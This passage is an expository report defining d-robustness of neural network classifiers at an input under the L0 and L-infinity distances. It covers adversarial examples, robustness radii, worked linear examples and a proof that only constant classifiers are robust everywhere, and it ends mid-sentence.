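# d-Robustness of Deep Neural Networks at an Input: Definition, Checking and Limits

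## Classifiers, inputs as points, and the L0 and L-infinity distances

A deep neural network (DNN) classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. Its developers adjust its numerical settings, often many thousands or millions of them, until it labels a collection of training examples well. The classifier is d-robust at a given input if every input within distance d of that one gets the same label. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, call this property local robustness and describe it as the main safety property for showing that a network resists small deliberate changes to its input. It is also commonly called pointwise robustness. An input within distance d that gets a different label is an adversarial example. An attack is a search for an adversarial example,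 and a verifier is a program that tries to prove that there is none.

The subject dates from 2013, when Szegedy and co-authors took image classifiers that performed well on test images and used an optimisation method that reliably found tiny changes to the images that would switch the label. According to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the human eye could not tell some of the altered photographs from the originals, and the same altered image would often mislead several networks with different architectures or training data. Much simpler linear classifiers had the same weakness. The usual measure of correctness, the probability of a wrong label averaged over the images a classifier is likely to meet, does not reveal this weakness, because a network with a low error rate can still mislabel images very close to ones it labels correctly.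 Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore used a condition on the individual decision, which requires the label to stay the same throughout a region around one given image. Researchers have since published many attacks, defences and attempted explanations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example.

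### The classifier as a function

An input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in the set $[0,1]^n$. This set is a square when n = 2 and a cube when n = 3, but images need far more coordinates. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives two typical cases: a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point with 3,072, because each of its 1,024 pixels needs a number for each of its three channels (red, green and blue). MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, uses the greyscale format, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, uses the colour format. Research on robustness uses both collections very often.

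The classifier is then a function f that takes a point in $[0,1]^n$ and returns m scores, one for each possible label. The label of x is the one with the highest score:

$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_{j} f_j(x)$$

Many networks convert the scores to probabilities at the end. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the label doesn't change. The label depends on the gap between the winning score and each of the others, which Deng and colleagues call the margin. A change to the input leaves the label the same as long as every margin stays above zero.

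Between input and scores lie the layers. Each unit in a layer (a neuron) multiplies the values from the layer before by its weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$$

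*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy network small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, two labels, and no biases. For the input (0, 1), the weighted sums in the first hidden layer are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second set of weights gives the sums 3, −2 and 8, which ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 8. One more round of weighted sums, without ReLU, would produce the two scores. Larger networks repeat the same arithmetic many more times. Even a small network for handwritten digits has over 60,000 parameters, according to the 2016 paper on safety verification.

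Weighted sums and ReLU are continuous, so a tiny change to the input cannot make a score jump. The label can therefore switch only where the two highest scores are equal. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the label. Suppose a network has two inputs and its two scores are $f_1(x) = x_1$ and $f_2(x) = x_2$. Its decision boundary is the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ of the square, with label 1 on one side and label 2 on the other. In a real ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces joined at angles, because the network is linear in any region where no ReLU switches on or off.

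Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use "classification boundary" for the line that the network has learned and "decision boundary" for a second line that the learned one does not match exactly. This report uses "decision boundary" for the line that the network has learned.

### Pixel values from 0 to 255 and from 0 to 1

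Digital images usually store each colour or grey value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts these values on a 0–1 scale, where neighbouring levels are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart. Papers use both scales, so a reader comparing two results has to check which scale each one uses. A change of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale is a change of 25.5 on the 0–255 scale.

The set $[0,1]^n$ contains every real number between 0 and 1, while an ordinary image file can hold only 256 values per channel. A change of exactly 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels, so no such file can store it. A proof that covers the whole continuous range also covers the storable images inside it, but the reverse does not hold. An adversarial example with values between the grey levels may stop being one after rounding. In their 2016 paper, Huang and colleagues instead used the fact that pixels take discrete values to justify a finite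 search.

### The two distances

The L0 distance between two inputs x and y is the number of coordinates in which they differ. It is also known as the Hamming distance. The L-infinity distance (or Chebyshev distance) is the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate:

$$L_0(x,y) = |\{\, i : x_i \neq y_i \,\}| \qquad\qquad L_\infty(x,y) = \max_i |x_i - y_i|$$

The L0 distance counts how many coordinates change, regardless of the size of the changes, while the L-infinity distance is the size of the largest change, regardless of how many coordinates change. In a greyscale image with 784 pixels, changing one pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white) gives an L0 distance of 1, the smallest possible for any change, and an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible. Changing every pixel of the original image by 0.01, a shift in shade that few people would notice, gives an L-infinity distance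 of only 0.01 but an L0 distance of 784, the largest possible.

L0 ignores the size of changes. As *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out, altering the same few coordinates, any number of times and by any amount, never produces an L0 distance greater than the number of those coordinates. Under most other distances, many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

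Both measures are proper distances. They are never negative, they are zero only when the two inputs are identical, and they give the same value in both directions. They also obey the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third input is never shorter than going directly. L0 obeys it because, if x and z differ in some coordinate, any third input y must differ from at least one of them there. The count for x and z therefore cannot exceed the count for x and y plus the count for y and z. The 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues incorrectly states that L0 breaks the triangle inequality.

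L0 is not a norm. A norm measures the length of a vector, and doubling a change must double its length. L-infinity has this property, but L0 does not, since changing one pixel by 0.2 and changing it by 0.4 both count as 1. The term "L0 norm", which is common in the literature, is therefore loose but harmless.

In a colour image, L0 can count either pixels or coordinates. Wu and colleagues use "pixel" for a position in the image and "dimension" for one of the n numbers, so each pixel in a colour image has three dimensions. Deng and colleagues count pixels, so changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel is a single change. Counted by coordinate, the same change has a distance of 3. If a network's label stays the same under every change to five pixels, it also stays the same under every change to five coordinates, because any five coordinates belong to at most five pixels. To guarantee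 the label under every change to five pixels, a coordinate count would have to cover every change to fifteen coordinates. The two counts agree for greyscale images, and the choice does not affect L-infinity. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that the same set-up also fits a text classifier, where an attacker replaces up to a given number of words and each word is a block of several numbers.

Researchers have used L0 less than the alternatives. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) attribute this mainly to the standard attacks of the time. These followed the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect, and they needed changes that vary smoothly, whereas L0 jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes. Ruan and colleagues still defended L0. They cited an experiment in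 which nearly all of the 349 participants could recognise images with up to about 5.6% of the pixels distorted (44 pixels in an MNIST image), and earlier findings that altering a single pixel was enough to switch the label in several networks. They also argued that an attacker who can only submit images and read the labels would find it easier to alter a few pixels than nearly all of them. That last argument is plausible for some settings, but it depends on who the attacker is.

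### The shapes of the two neighbourhoods

The d-neighbourhood of x is the set of all allowed inputs within distance d of x. Under L-infinity, each coordinate can independently take any value between $x_i - d$ and $x_i + d$, as long as it stays within $[0,1]$. The neighbourhood is therefore a cube centred at x with sides of length 2d, minus any part outside $[0,1]^n$. For example, a black pixel can only get lighter.

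For 784 pixels and d = 0.01, this cube takes up at most about $10^{-1332}$ of the volume of the input space, but it can still contain far too many images to check one by one. A pixel that is not close to pure black or pure white can take five of the 256 grey levels within 0.01 of its original value (its own level and two on either side). If every pixel can take five levels, the cube contains $5^{784}$ storable images, or roughly $10^{548}$.

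For each choice of d coordinates, Ruan and colleagues define a set of inputs in which those coordinates can take any value from 0 to 1 and the rest keep their values from x. The L0 neighbourhood is the union of these sets. Each set is a slice through x that spans the whole input range in d directions and has no thickness in the others. For a 784-pixel greyscale image, the slices are 784 line segments that cross at x when d = 1, and 306,936 flat squares when d = 2. Deng and colleagues calculate that there are about 2.4 × 10¹² slices when d = 5.

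Unlike a cube, this union is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its members can leave it. Suppose image A is the original with one pixel made white, and image B is the original with a different pixel made white. Both are at L0 distance 1 from the original. The image halfway between A and B has two altered pixels, each partly whitened, so its distance is 2. Checking the smallest box that contains all the slices does not help, because, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observe, that box is the entire input space, and no useful classifier gives every input the same label.

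Except at extreme values of d, neither kind of neighbourhood contains the other, so a constant label on one does not guarantee a constant label on the other. For example, the two-input network with the diagonal boundary assigns label 1 to the point (0.6, 0.5). The nearest point of the diagonal under L-infinity is (0.55, 0.55), at a distance of 0.05, so the cube (here a square) with d = 0.04 lies entirely on the label-1 side. The L0 neighbourhood with d = 1 is a cross made of the horizontal and vertical lines through the point, extending to the edges of the input square. Both lines cross the diagonal, and lowering only the first coordinate from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the label to 2.

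## Stating a d-robustness claim and defining adversarial examples from it

Let N(x) stand for the label that a classifier gives the input x, which is the index of the highest score. The classifier is d-robust at x if

$$\text{for all } x' \in [0,1]^n:\quad \text{distance}(x,x') \le d \;\Rightarrow\; N(x') = N(x)$$

The distance is either L0 or L-infinity, and the arrow means "implies". The input x and the number d stay fixed while x' ranges over every allowed input. An x' farther than d from x can have any label. Because the claim says "for all", one neighbour with a different label refutes it, and proving it requires showing that every neighbour has the same label as x.

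When d = 0, the only neighbour of x is x itself, so every classifier is 0-robust at every input. Reducing d never adds neighbours, so a classifier that is d-robust at x is also robust there for every smaller d.

The claim is false exactly when some neighbour has a different label:

$$\text{there exists } x' \in [0,1]^n:\quad \text{distance}(x,x') \le d \;\text{ and }\; N(x') \ne N(x)$$

An adversarial example is a counterexample to the robustness formula, meaning a point x' within distance d of x that has a different label from x. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) define it this way in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) instead define the adversarial example first, then call a classifier robust around x if x has none. Verifiers search for a counterexample directly. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial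 Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ask a solver for a point in the neighbourhood with any label other than that of x. Any such point is an adversarial example, and if the solver shows that none exists, the network is d-robust at x.

The order of "for all" and "there exists" matters when a definition refers to a region rather than to the label of x. The survey by Huang and colleagues correctly states in words that the same label must have the highest score at every input in the region. But its formula begins "for all x, there exists a label l", which lets l change from one input to the next. Every network satisfies that formula, because at each input some label has the highest score. The correct formula puts "there exists a label l" first.

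### The same definition in three notations

Papers use different letters and names for these ideas. The table matches the terms above with those of Katz and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues. The Bastani paper, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), uses only the L-infinity distance.

| Term above | Bastani and colleagues | Katz and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
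|---|---|---|---|
| input x | x\* | x₀ | α |
| label N(x) | f(x\*) | N(x₀) | N(α) |
| bound d | ε | δ | d |
| d-robust at x | (x\*, ε)-robust | δ-locally-robust at x₀ | non-targeted safety |
| robustness radius | pointwise robustness, ρ(f, x\*) | no separate name | maximum safe radius |

The letters can be confusing because their meanings vary between sources. Katz and colleagues also define a "(δ, ε)-locally-robust" network, in which ε limits the change in the scores, not the distance. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), d is the number of input coordinates and ε is the bound on the distance.

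### Targeted and untargeted claims

The definition above is untargeted, since any change of label violates it. A targeted claim is that no input within distance d of x gets one particular wrong label c. For a traffic-sign classifier, a developer might care much more about "stop" turning into "speed limit 80" than about "stop" turning into "no entry". Wu and colleagues define a separate set of adversarial examples for each class c. Targeted safety means that the set for c is empty, and untargeted safety means that all of these sets are empty. With ten labels, an untargeted claim is therefore equivalent to nine targeted claims together, one for each wrong label.

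Untargeted attacks are easier for an attacker than targeted ones because any wrong label will do. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that they are also harder to defend against, for the same reason. A proof that "stop" cannot become "speed limit 80" does not rule out the other wrong labels.

Bastani and colleagues use the same split to find the nearest adversarial example. They define a separate distance for each wrong label and take the smallest. To save time, they search only for inputs that receive the label with the second-highest score at x, and this shortcut can miss the nearest adversarial example. Suppose a classifier with one input x gives label 1 a score of 1, label 2 a score of 0.9, and label 3 a score of 10x − 4.5. At x = 0.5 the scores are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, so the shortcut searches only for label 2, which never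 has the highest score. It therefore misses the adversarial examples just above x = 0.55, where label 3 has the highest score.

### The robustness radius

A d-robustness claim gets a yes or a no for one value of d. The robustness radius covers all values of d at once. It is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label:

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\, \text{distance}(x,x') : x' \in [0,1]^n,\; N(x') \ne N(x) \,\}$$

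The symbol inf (infimum) means the largest number that is not above any of the distances in the set. A minimum may not exist, because the distances to adversarial examples can approach a value without reaching it, just as there is no smallest number above zero. The classifier is d-robust at x if d is below ρ(x), and is not if d is above ρ(x). If the two are equal, robustness depends on whether an adversarial example lies at exactly that distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* avoids this case by calling x robust only if its radius is strictly greater than the bound.

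Izza and Marques-Silva describe a small classifier that illustrates how the radius relates to known examples. It takes a single number as input and was trained on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The learned rule gives label 1 when 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least zero, so the label switches at about x = 0.6946. At x = 0.7, the radius is at most 0.3, because the classifier gives label 0 to the training point 0.4. Izza and Marques-Silva add that, according to the learned rule, a change of 0.1 is enough to switch the label. The true radius is about 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the point where the label switches.

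The distance to any input with a different label is an upper bound on the radius, but it can be very loose. A lower bound requires a proof that every input closer than the stated distance has the same label. Published values can also be capped. Wu and colleagues search only up to a chosen distance d. If they find no adversarial example within it, they set the maximum safe radius to a number slightly greater than d, which means only that the radius is more than d.

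Katz and colleagues note that a solver that can check robustness at a single d can also be used to find the robustness radius, to any desired precision, by binary search. The search tries a larger d if the network is robust at the current one and a smaller d if it isn't, halving the remaining interval each time. This works because a network that is robust at one d is also robust at every smaller d.

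### Two linear classifiers at one input

A linear classifier has no hidden layers, so a reader can find its radius by hand. Take the input x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and two classifiers with these scores:

$$s_A(x) = 4x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4 - 2.5 \qquad\qquad s_B(x) = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + 2x_4 - 2.5$$

Each classifier gives label 1 if its score is zero or more, and label 2 otherwise. (In the form with one score per label, label 2 would have a constant score of 0.) The weights of each classifier add up to 8, so both scores at x are 8 × 0.5 − 2.5 = 1.5, and both classifiers give x label 1.

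Under L-infinity, an attacker can move all four coordinates at the same time, each by up to d. Every weight is positive, so the most damaging change lowers every coordinate by d, which lowers the score by 4d + d + d + 2d = 8d for A and by 2d + 2d + 2d + 2d = 8d for B. The score reaches zero when 8d = 1.5:

$$\rho_\infty = \frac{1.5}{8} = 0.1875$$

With d = 0.18, the lowest score in the neighbourhood is 1.5 − 1.44 = 0.06, so both classifiers are 0.18-robust at x. With d = 0.19, the point (0.31, 0.31, 0.31, 0.31) has a score of −0.02 under both classifiers and is an adversarial example.

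The same calculation works for any linear classifier with two labels, as long as the changed coordinates stay between 0 and 1. The radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, because an attacker raises the coordinates whose weights have the opposite sign to the score and lowers the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that for other distances of the same family, the dual norm of the weights replaces this sum.

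Under L0, an attacker can change only a limited number of coordinates but can move each of them anywhere between 0 and 1. Moving a coordinate from 0.5 to 0 lowers the score by half its weight. For A, moving the first coordinate to 0 lowers the score by 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is more than the score of 1.5 at x. The resulting point (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a score of −0.5 and gets label 2, so A is not 1-robust at x. For B, changing one coordinate lowers the score by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves a score of at least 0.5. Changing two coordinates can lower it by 2, as at (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), where the score is −0.5. B is therefore 1-robust at x but not 2-robust.

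| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Score at x | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| L-infinity radius | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Largest fall in score from one coordinate | 2 | 1 |
| L0 radius | 1 | 2 |
| 1-robust at x under L0 | no | yes |

The L-infinity radius depends on the sum of the weights, which is the same for both classifiers. The L0 radius depends on how much of that sum comes from a few coordinates, and half of A's total comes from the first one. Someone who measured only the L-infinity radius would find no difference between A and B at this input.

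The complete claim about B is that it gives label 1 to every point of $[0,1]^4$ that differs from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in at most one coordinate. Saying only "B is robust" leaves out nearly all of this. Dreossi and colleagues divide a claim into three constraints: which inputs are admissible, how far they can be from x, and what change of behaviour counts as a failure. Authors choose all three differently, and some of the differences are easy to overlook.

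### The label that the neighbours have to match

The formula compares the label the network gives each neighbour with the label it gives x. Other definitions compare the neighbour's label with the true label instead. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the published definitions into three kinds. In the table, c(x) is the true label of x.

| Definition | x' is adversarial if | Information needed besides the network |
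|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | N(x') ≠ N(x) | none |
| Corrupted instance | N(x') ≠ c(x) | the true label of x |
| Error region | N(x') ≠ c(x') | the true label of every neighbour |

Suppose a network gives the label 1 to a handwritten 7 and to all of its neighbours. Under the prediction-change definition, the network is d-robust at this image. Under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, the claim fails for every d, because the network misclassifies the original image, which makes it an adversarial example at distance 0. If the network labels x correctly, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree. If every neighbour also has the same true label as x, all three agree. Diochnos and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable for altered photographs that still look the same to a person, but they show that the definitions can give very different results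 in other settings.

Their example uses strings of bits (0s and 1s) and the L0 distance. The true rule has a list of positions and answers "yes" if the string has a 1 in every position on the list. The classifier works in the same way but may have learned a different list. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the average distance from a random string to the nearest adversarial example. By prediction change, if the classifier's list has k positions, the average is

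$$\frac{k}{2} + 2^{-k}$$

because about half of the k bits are 0 in a random string, and the answer stays "no" until every one of them becomes 1. (The second term comes from the rare string that already has a 1 in every position on the list, where one flip is enough.) For a list of 100 positions, the average is about 50 flips.

Suppose the true list has only two positions. Flipping at most two bits makes the true answer "yes", but the classifier almost always still answers "no" because many of its 100 bits are still 0. By the theorem for the error-region definition, the average distance to a wrong answer is at most 3, although changing the classifier's answer takes about 50 flips on average. If the classifier has learned exactly the right list, it makes no errors, so the error-region distance is infinite, but the prediction-change distance is still about half the length of the list.

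Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default for this reason. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that true labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable, so this definition typically can't be measured, and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. d-robustness uses the prediction-change definition. A verifier can determine whether it holds using only the network, x and d, but someone has to check separately whether N(x) is correct, and the result does not show whether some neighbour's true class differs from that of x.

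Definitions in the literature do not always match the explanations around them. Katz and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both introduce adversarial examples as altered versions of correctly classified inputs, but their formulas compare only the two predicted labels. Nolte and colleagues include correct classification of x in the definition. The survey by Huang and colleagues also requires a human judge to give x and x' the same label. *When to Trust AI* (2023) and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) define an adversarial example by comparison with the true label of x. A convenient solution, used in *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023), is to say that the network is locally robust in a neighbourhood "with respect to" a label y, which can be either the predicted label or the true one.

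### Neighbours at exactly distance d, and ties

Most of these definitions include neighbours at exactly distance d, but Katz and colleagues write "at most" in their main definition and "less than" in a later one, which they then encode for the solver as "at most". With real-valued inputs and the L-infinity distance, the choice affects only the outer surface of the neighbourhood. Under L0, "less than two" allows only one coordinate to change, while "at most two" allows two. B is robust at x under the first definition but not the second. The choice also matters for stored images under L-infinity, where "less than 8/255" means "at most 7/255".

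Whether a classifier is d-robust at x can also depend on which label an input gets when two scores are equal. The 0.1875-neighbourhood of x contains the point (0.3125, 0.3125, 0.3125, 0.3125), where A and B both have a score of zero. The rule above gives a zero score label 1, so both classifiers are 0.1875-robust at x. If a zero score meant label 2, neither would be, though the radius would still be 0.1875.

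Nolte and colleagues break ties in favour of the label with the smallest index, which treats the two sides of a boundary differently. For example, the network from the previous section has the diagonal of the square as its boundary. The points (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) are mirror images across it, with labels 1 and 2, and both are at L-infinity distance 0.05 from the tied point (0.55, 0.55). The rule gives the tied point label 1, so the network is 0.05-robust at the first point but not at the second.

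For Bastani and colleagues, a tied input has both labels, so it already counts as an adversarial example. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) is similarly strict. It requires a quantity Δ to stay below zero throughout the neighbourhood, so an input where Δ is exactly zero is adversarial. Katz and colleagues give an input a label only if one score is strictly the highest, so a tied input has no label. Read literally, their definition then fails if a neighbour is tied, because that neighbour lacks x's label, but their solver query would not find the neighbour, because it has no other label. Ties are rare in practice, and the simplest way to avoid the problem is to claim a d slightly below the radius.

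### The allowed inputs

Allowing more inputs adds neighbours, which makes the claim stronger. The formula above allows every point of $[0,1]^n$. Nolte and colleagues take neighbours from all real vectors, including ones with negative pixel values, which no image can have. Without the limits 0 and 1, B would no longer be 1-robust at x under L0, because an attacker could lower a single coordinate from 0.5 to −0.3, which lowers the score by 1.6 and changes the label. No other linear classifier with a non-zero weight would be 1-robust at x either.

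Restricting the inputs to storable images has the opposite effect. Suppose all four coordinates are 128/255, a storable grey level close to 0.5. Both classifiers have a score of about 1.5157 there, and the L-infinity radius over real-valued inputs is about 0.1895, or 48.3 grey levels. With d = 0.19, an attacker who can use real values can change the label. In a stored image, the same bound lets each pixel change by at most 48 levels. This lowers the score by at most 8 × 48/255, or about 1.5059, so it stays just above zero. Both classifiers are therefore 0.19-robust at this input over storable images but not over real-valued ones.

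Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three cases. In the first, every point counts. In the second, a point counts only if it satisfies stated constraints, which they add to the definition as a condition on x'. For a loan classifier, the constraints might exclude applications in which the applicant's age contradicts the date of birth. In the third, the inputs follow a probability distribution, and the result holds only with a certain confidence. They note that tools based on automated reasoning use the first case, while methods that sample inputs give guarantees of the third kind. An adversarial example from the first case may be an input that could never occur, and whether that matters depends on what the developer wants to know.

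### Definitions based on scores

Some definitions restrict changes in the scores as well as the label. Katz and colleagues proposed requiring every label's score to change by less than ε throughout the neighbourhood. They preferred this to the ordinary definition because it also makes sense at inputs near a boundary, where the label normally changes but the scores should not jump suddenly. They tested it on one network from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, at five arbitrary inputs, with the distance bound fixed at 0.018. The property held at three of the inputs with ε = 0.01, at four with ε = 0.02, and at all five with ε = 0.03.

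Neither this property nor d-robustness implies the other. If the top two scores at x are 0.50 and 0.49, a change to 0.49 and 0.50 stays within ε = 0.02 but switches the label. The winning score could also fall from 0.99 to 0.60, which is more than ε, without changing the label. The score-based property guarantees that the label stays the same when the gap between the top two scores at x is at least 2ε, because the winner loses less than ε and each rival gains less than ε.

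*RoMA* (2021), which describes a method for measuring robustness, weakens the claim instead. It counts a neighbour as an adversarial example only if the network mislabels it with confidence above some threshold. A neighbour mislabelled with 20% confidence would not count. This may be sensible for a system that ignores low-confidence answers, but a network can pass this test without being d-robust.

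### Choosing the distance and d

A value of d has no meaning unless the distance is known, and published accounts sometimes disagree about which distance even a well-known paper used. Bastani and colleagues say the original attack by Szegedy and co-authors minimises the L-infinity size of the change, while Dreossi and colleagues say it minimises the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Other kinds of data may need a different distance. For a spam filter, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* uses the Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits that turn one text into another, so deleting one word is a change of 1.

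For images, the usual principle is that d should be small enough for a person to give every neighbour the same label as the original. Bastani and colleagues followed this principle and used a bound of 20 on the 0–255 scale (about 0.078) for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The most common L-infinity values are now 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (about 0.016) for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. These values are conventions that make results comparable and are not based on a measured limit of human vision.

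A value as large as d = 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST because most pixels in its images are close to pure black or pure white. A black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so the digit and its background remain at least 0.4 apart. A colour photograph contains many shades that differ by much less than 0.3, so the same bound could erase most of its detail. With d = 8/255, each channel of a pixel can move by up to eight levels in either direction.

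The claim also becomes hopeless at d = 0.5 under L-infinity. Every image then has a uniformly grey image among its neighbours, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. A classifier could therefore be d-robust only at images that have the same label as the grey one.

Using a single d for a whole collection of inputs is a simplification. Katz and colleagues point out that an input deep inside the region of one class should have a large radius, while a very small one may be acceptable for an input near the border between two classes. For example, an image of a clear 7 should have a larger d than an image of something between a 1 and a 7. They list the need to set d separately for each input as one of the main drawbacks of the definition, and they leave the choice of inputs and bounds as an open problem.

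Under L0, d is a number of pixels or coordinates, and the values used in practice vary more. One pixel is the smallest useful value. Larger values are harder to verify because the number of cases grows quickly, as Deng and colleagues' calculation for five pixels shows. Image size also matters, since five pixels are about 0.6% of an MNIST image but only about 0.01% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. For a particular attacker, d could be the number of pixels or sensor readings the attacker can control.

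L0 counts the inputs that change, so d should be a whole number. A bound of 2.7 allows the same changes as a bound of 2, and a bound below 1 allows no change at all. Izza and Marques-Silva overlook this in an example with a two-input classifier. They write the distance as L0 and conclude that the label at (0, 1) is safe for a bound of 0.5 but can change for a bound of 0.7, when the first input moves from 0 to 0.7. These numbers make sense under L-infinity, where the radius is about 0.695. Under L0, both bounds allow only the point (0, 1) itself, and the radius is 1 because changing the first input alone can switch the label.

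The term "maximum safe radius" is also ambiguous under L0, because L0 distances are whole numbers. Wu and colleagues define it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which for B under L0 is 2. Ruan and colleagues describe it as the largest radius of a neighbourhood that contains no adversarial example, which for B is 1. The two definitions agree under L-infinity but differ by one under L0. A reader who finds an L0 radius of 2 in a paper therefore has to check whether two changes are safe or enough to switch the label.

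## Why d-robustness belongs to an input and not to the whole network

A d-robustness claim must specify a network, an input, a distance measure and a value of d. "This network is 0.1-robust" gives only the network and d, so it is incomplete, like "the station is two kilometres away" with no starting point. A reader can often guess the distance measure from the context, but not the input, and whether the network is 0.1-robust changes from one input to another even for a very simple classifier.

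Classifier B from the previous section doubles the sum of its four coordinates, subtracts 2.5, and gives label 1 if the score is zero or more. At x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 1.5. At y = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) it is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. The weights still add up to 8, so the L-infinity radius at y is 0.7/8 = 0.0875. Under L0, moving one coordinate of y from 0.4 to 0 lowers the score by 0.8 to −0.1, which switches the label.

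| Classifier B | at x | at y |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Label | 1 | 1 |
| L-infinity radius | 0.1875 | 0.0875 |
| L0 radius | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1-robust under L-infinity | yes | no |
| 1-robust under L0 | yes | no |

Network B is 0.1-robust at x but not at y. Both columns describe the same network, and the results differ only because y lies closer to the decision boundary.

### Only a constant classifier is d-robust everywhere

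A better network cannot remove this dependence on the input. Suppose some network is d-robust at every point of $[0,1]^n$ under L-infinity, for one fixed d above 0. Take any two inputs a and b, and let D be the distance between them. The straight line from a to b stays inside $[0,1]^n$. Divide it into k equal steps, with k at least D/d:

$$z_j = a + \frac{j}{k}(b-a), \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, k$$

Neighbouring points on this list are D/k apart, which is at most d. The network is d-robust at $z_0$, so it gives $z_1$ the same label as $z_0$. It is also d-robust at $z_1$, so it gives $z_2$ that label, and so on up to $z_k$, which is b. So a and b have the same label, and since they could be any two inputs, the network gives every input the same label. D is at most 1, so ten steps are enough for d = 0.1 and 32 for d = 8/255.

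Under L0, the proof replaces the coordinates of a with those of b, one at a time, until the input is b. Each step changes at most one coordinate, so a network that is d-robust at every input, for some d ≥ 1, cannot change its label at any step.

The path also shows where a particular network is not robust. As the input moves from x to (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) in steps of 0.1, B's scores are 1.5, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.9. The label switches between (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so B is not 0.1-robust at either point. Setting the coordinates of x to 0 one by one gives the scores 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The label switches when the second coordinate becomes 0, so B is not 1-robust at (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), even though it is 1-robust at x.

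The proof does not depend on the architecture or the training, so it applies to every classifier. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) give the argument for short steps in one sentence of *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, which analyses networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They conclude that the definition makes sense only around a well-chosen reference input.

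The L0 proof also works for stored images, because every image on the path takes each pixel value from a or b. The L-infinity proof needs d to be at least 1/255, so that a step can move a pixel by one grey level. If d is smaller, a stored image's only stored neighbour is itself, so every network is d-robust at every stored image. Izza and Marques-Silva make the same exception for inputs that can change only in steps of a fixed size.

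When inputs are real-valued, any line between two inputs with different labels contains a point where the label switches. Inputs arbitrarily close to that point have different labels, so the classifier is not d-robust there for any d above 0. For B, one such point is (0.3125, 0.3125, 0.3125, 0.3125). The classifier is d-robust at every input away from the decision boundary for some d above 0, but no single d works for all of these inputs.

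The theorem guarantees that some inputs fail, but they may be few. For B under L-infinity with d = 0.01, the inputs that fail are those whose coordinates add up to between about 1.21 and 1.29, which take up about 2.5% of the volume of $[0,1]^4$. Under L0 with d = 1, failing inputs take up about 56%, because an attacker can move any one coordinate all the way to 0 or 1.

### What carries over to other inputs

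A proof at one input does give some information about the inputs near it. Suppose a network is d-robust at x, and w is an input at distance r from x, with r at most d. Take any input z within distance d − r of w. By the triangle inequality,

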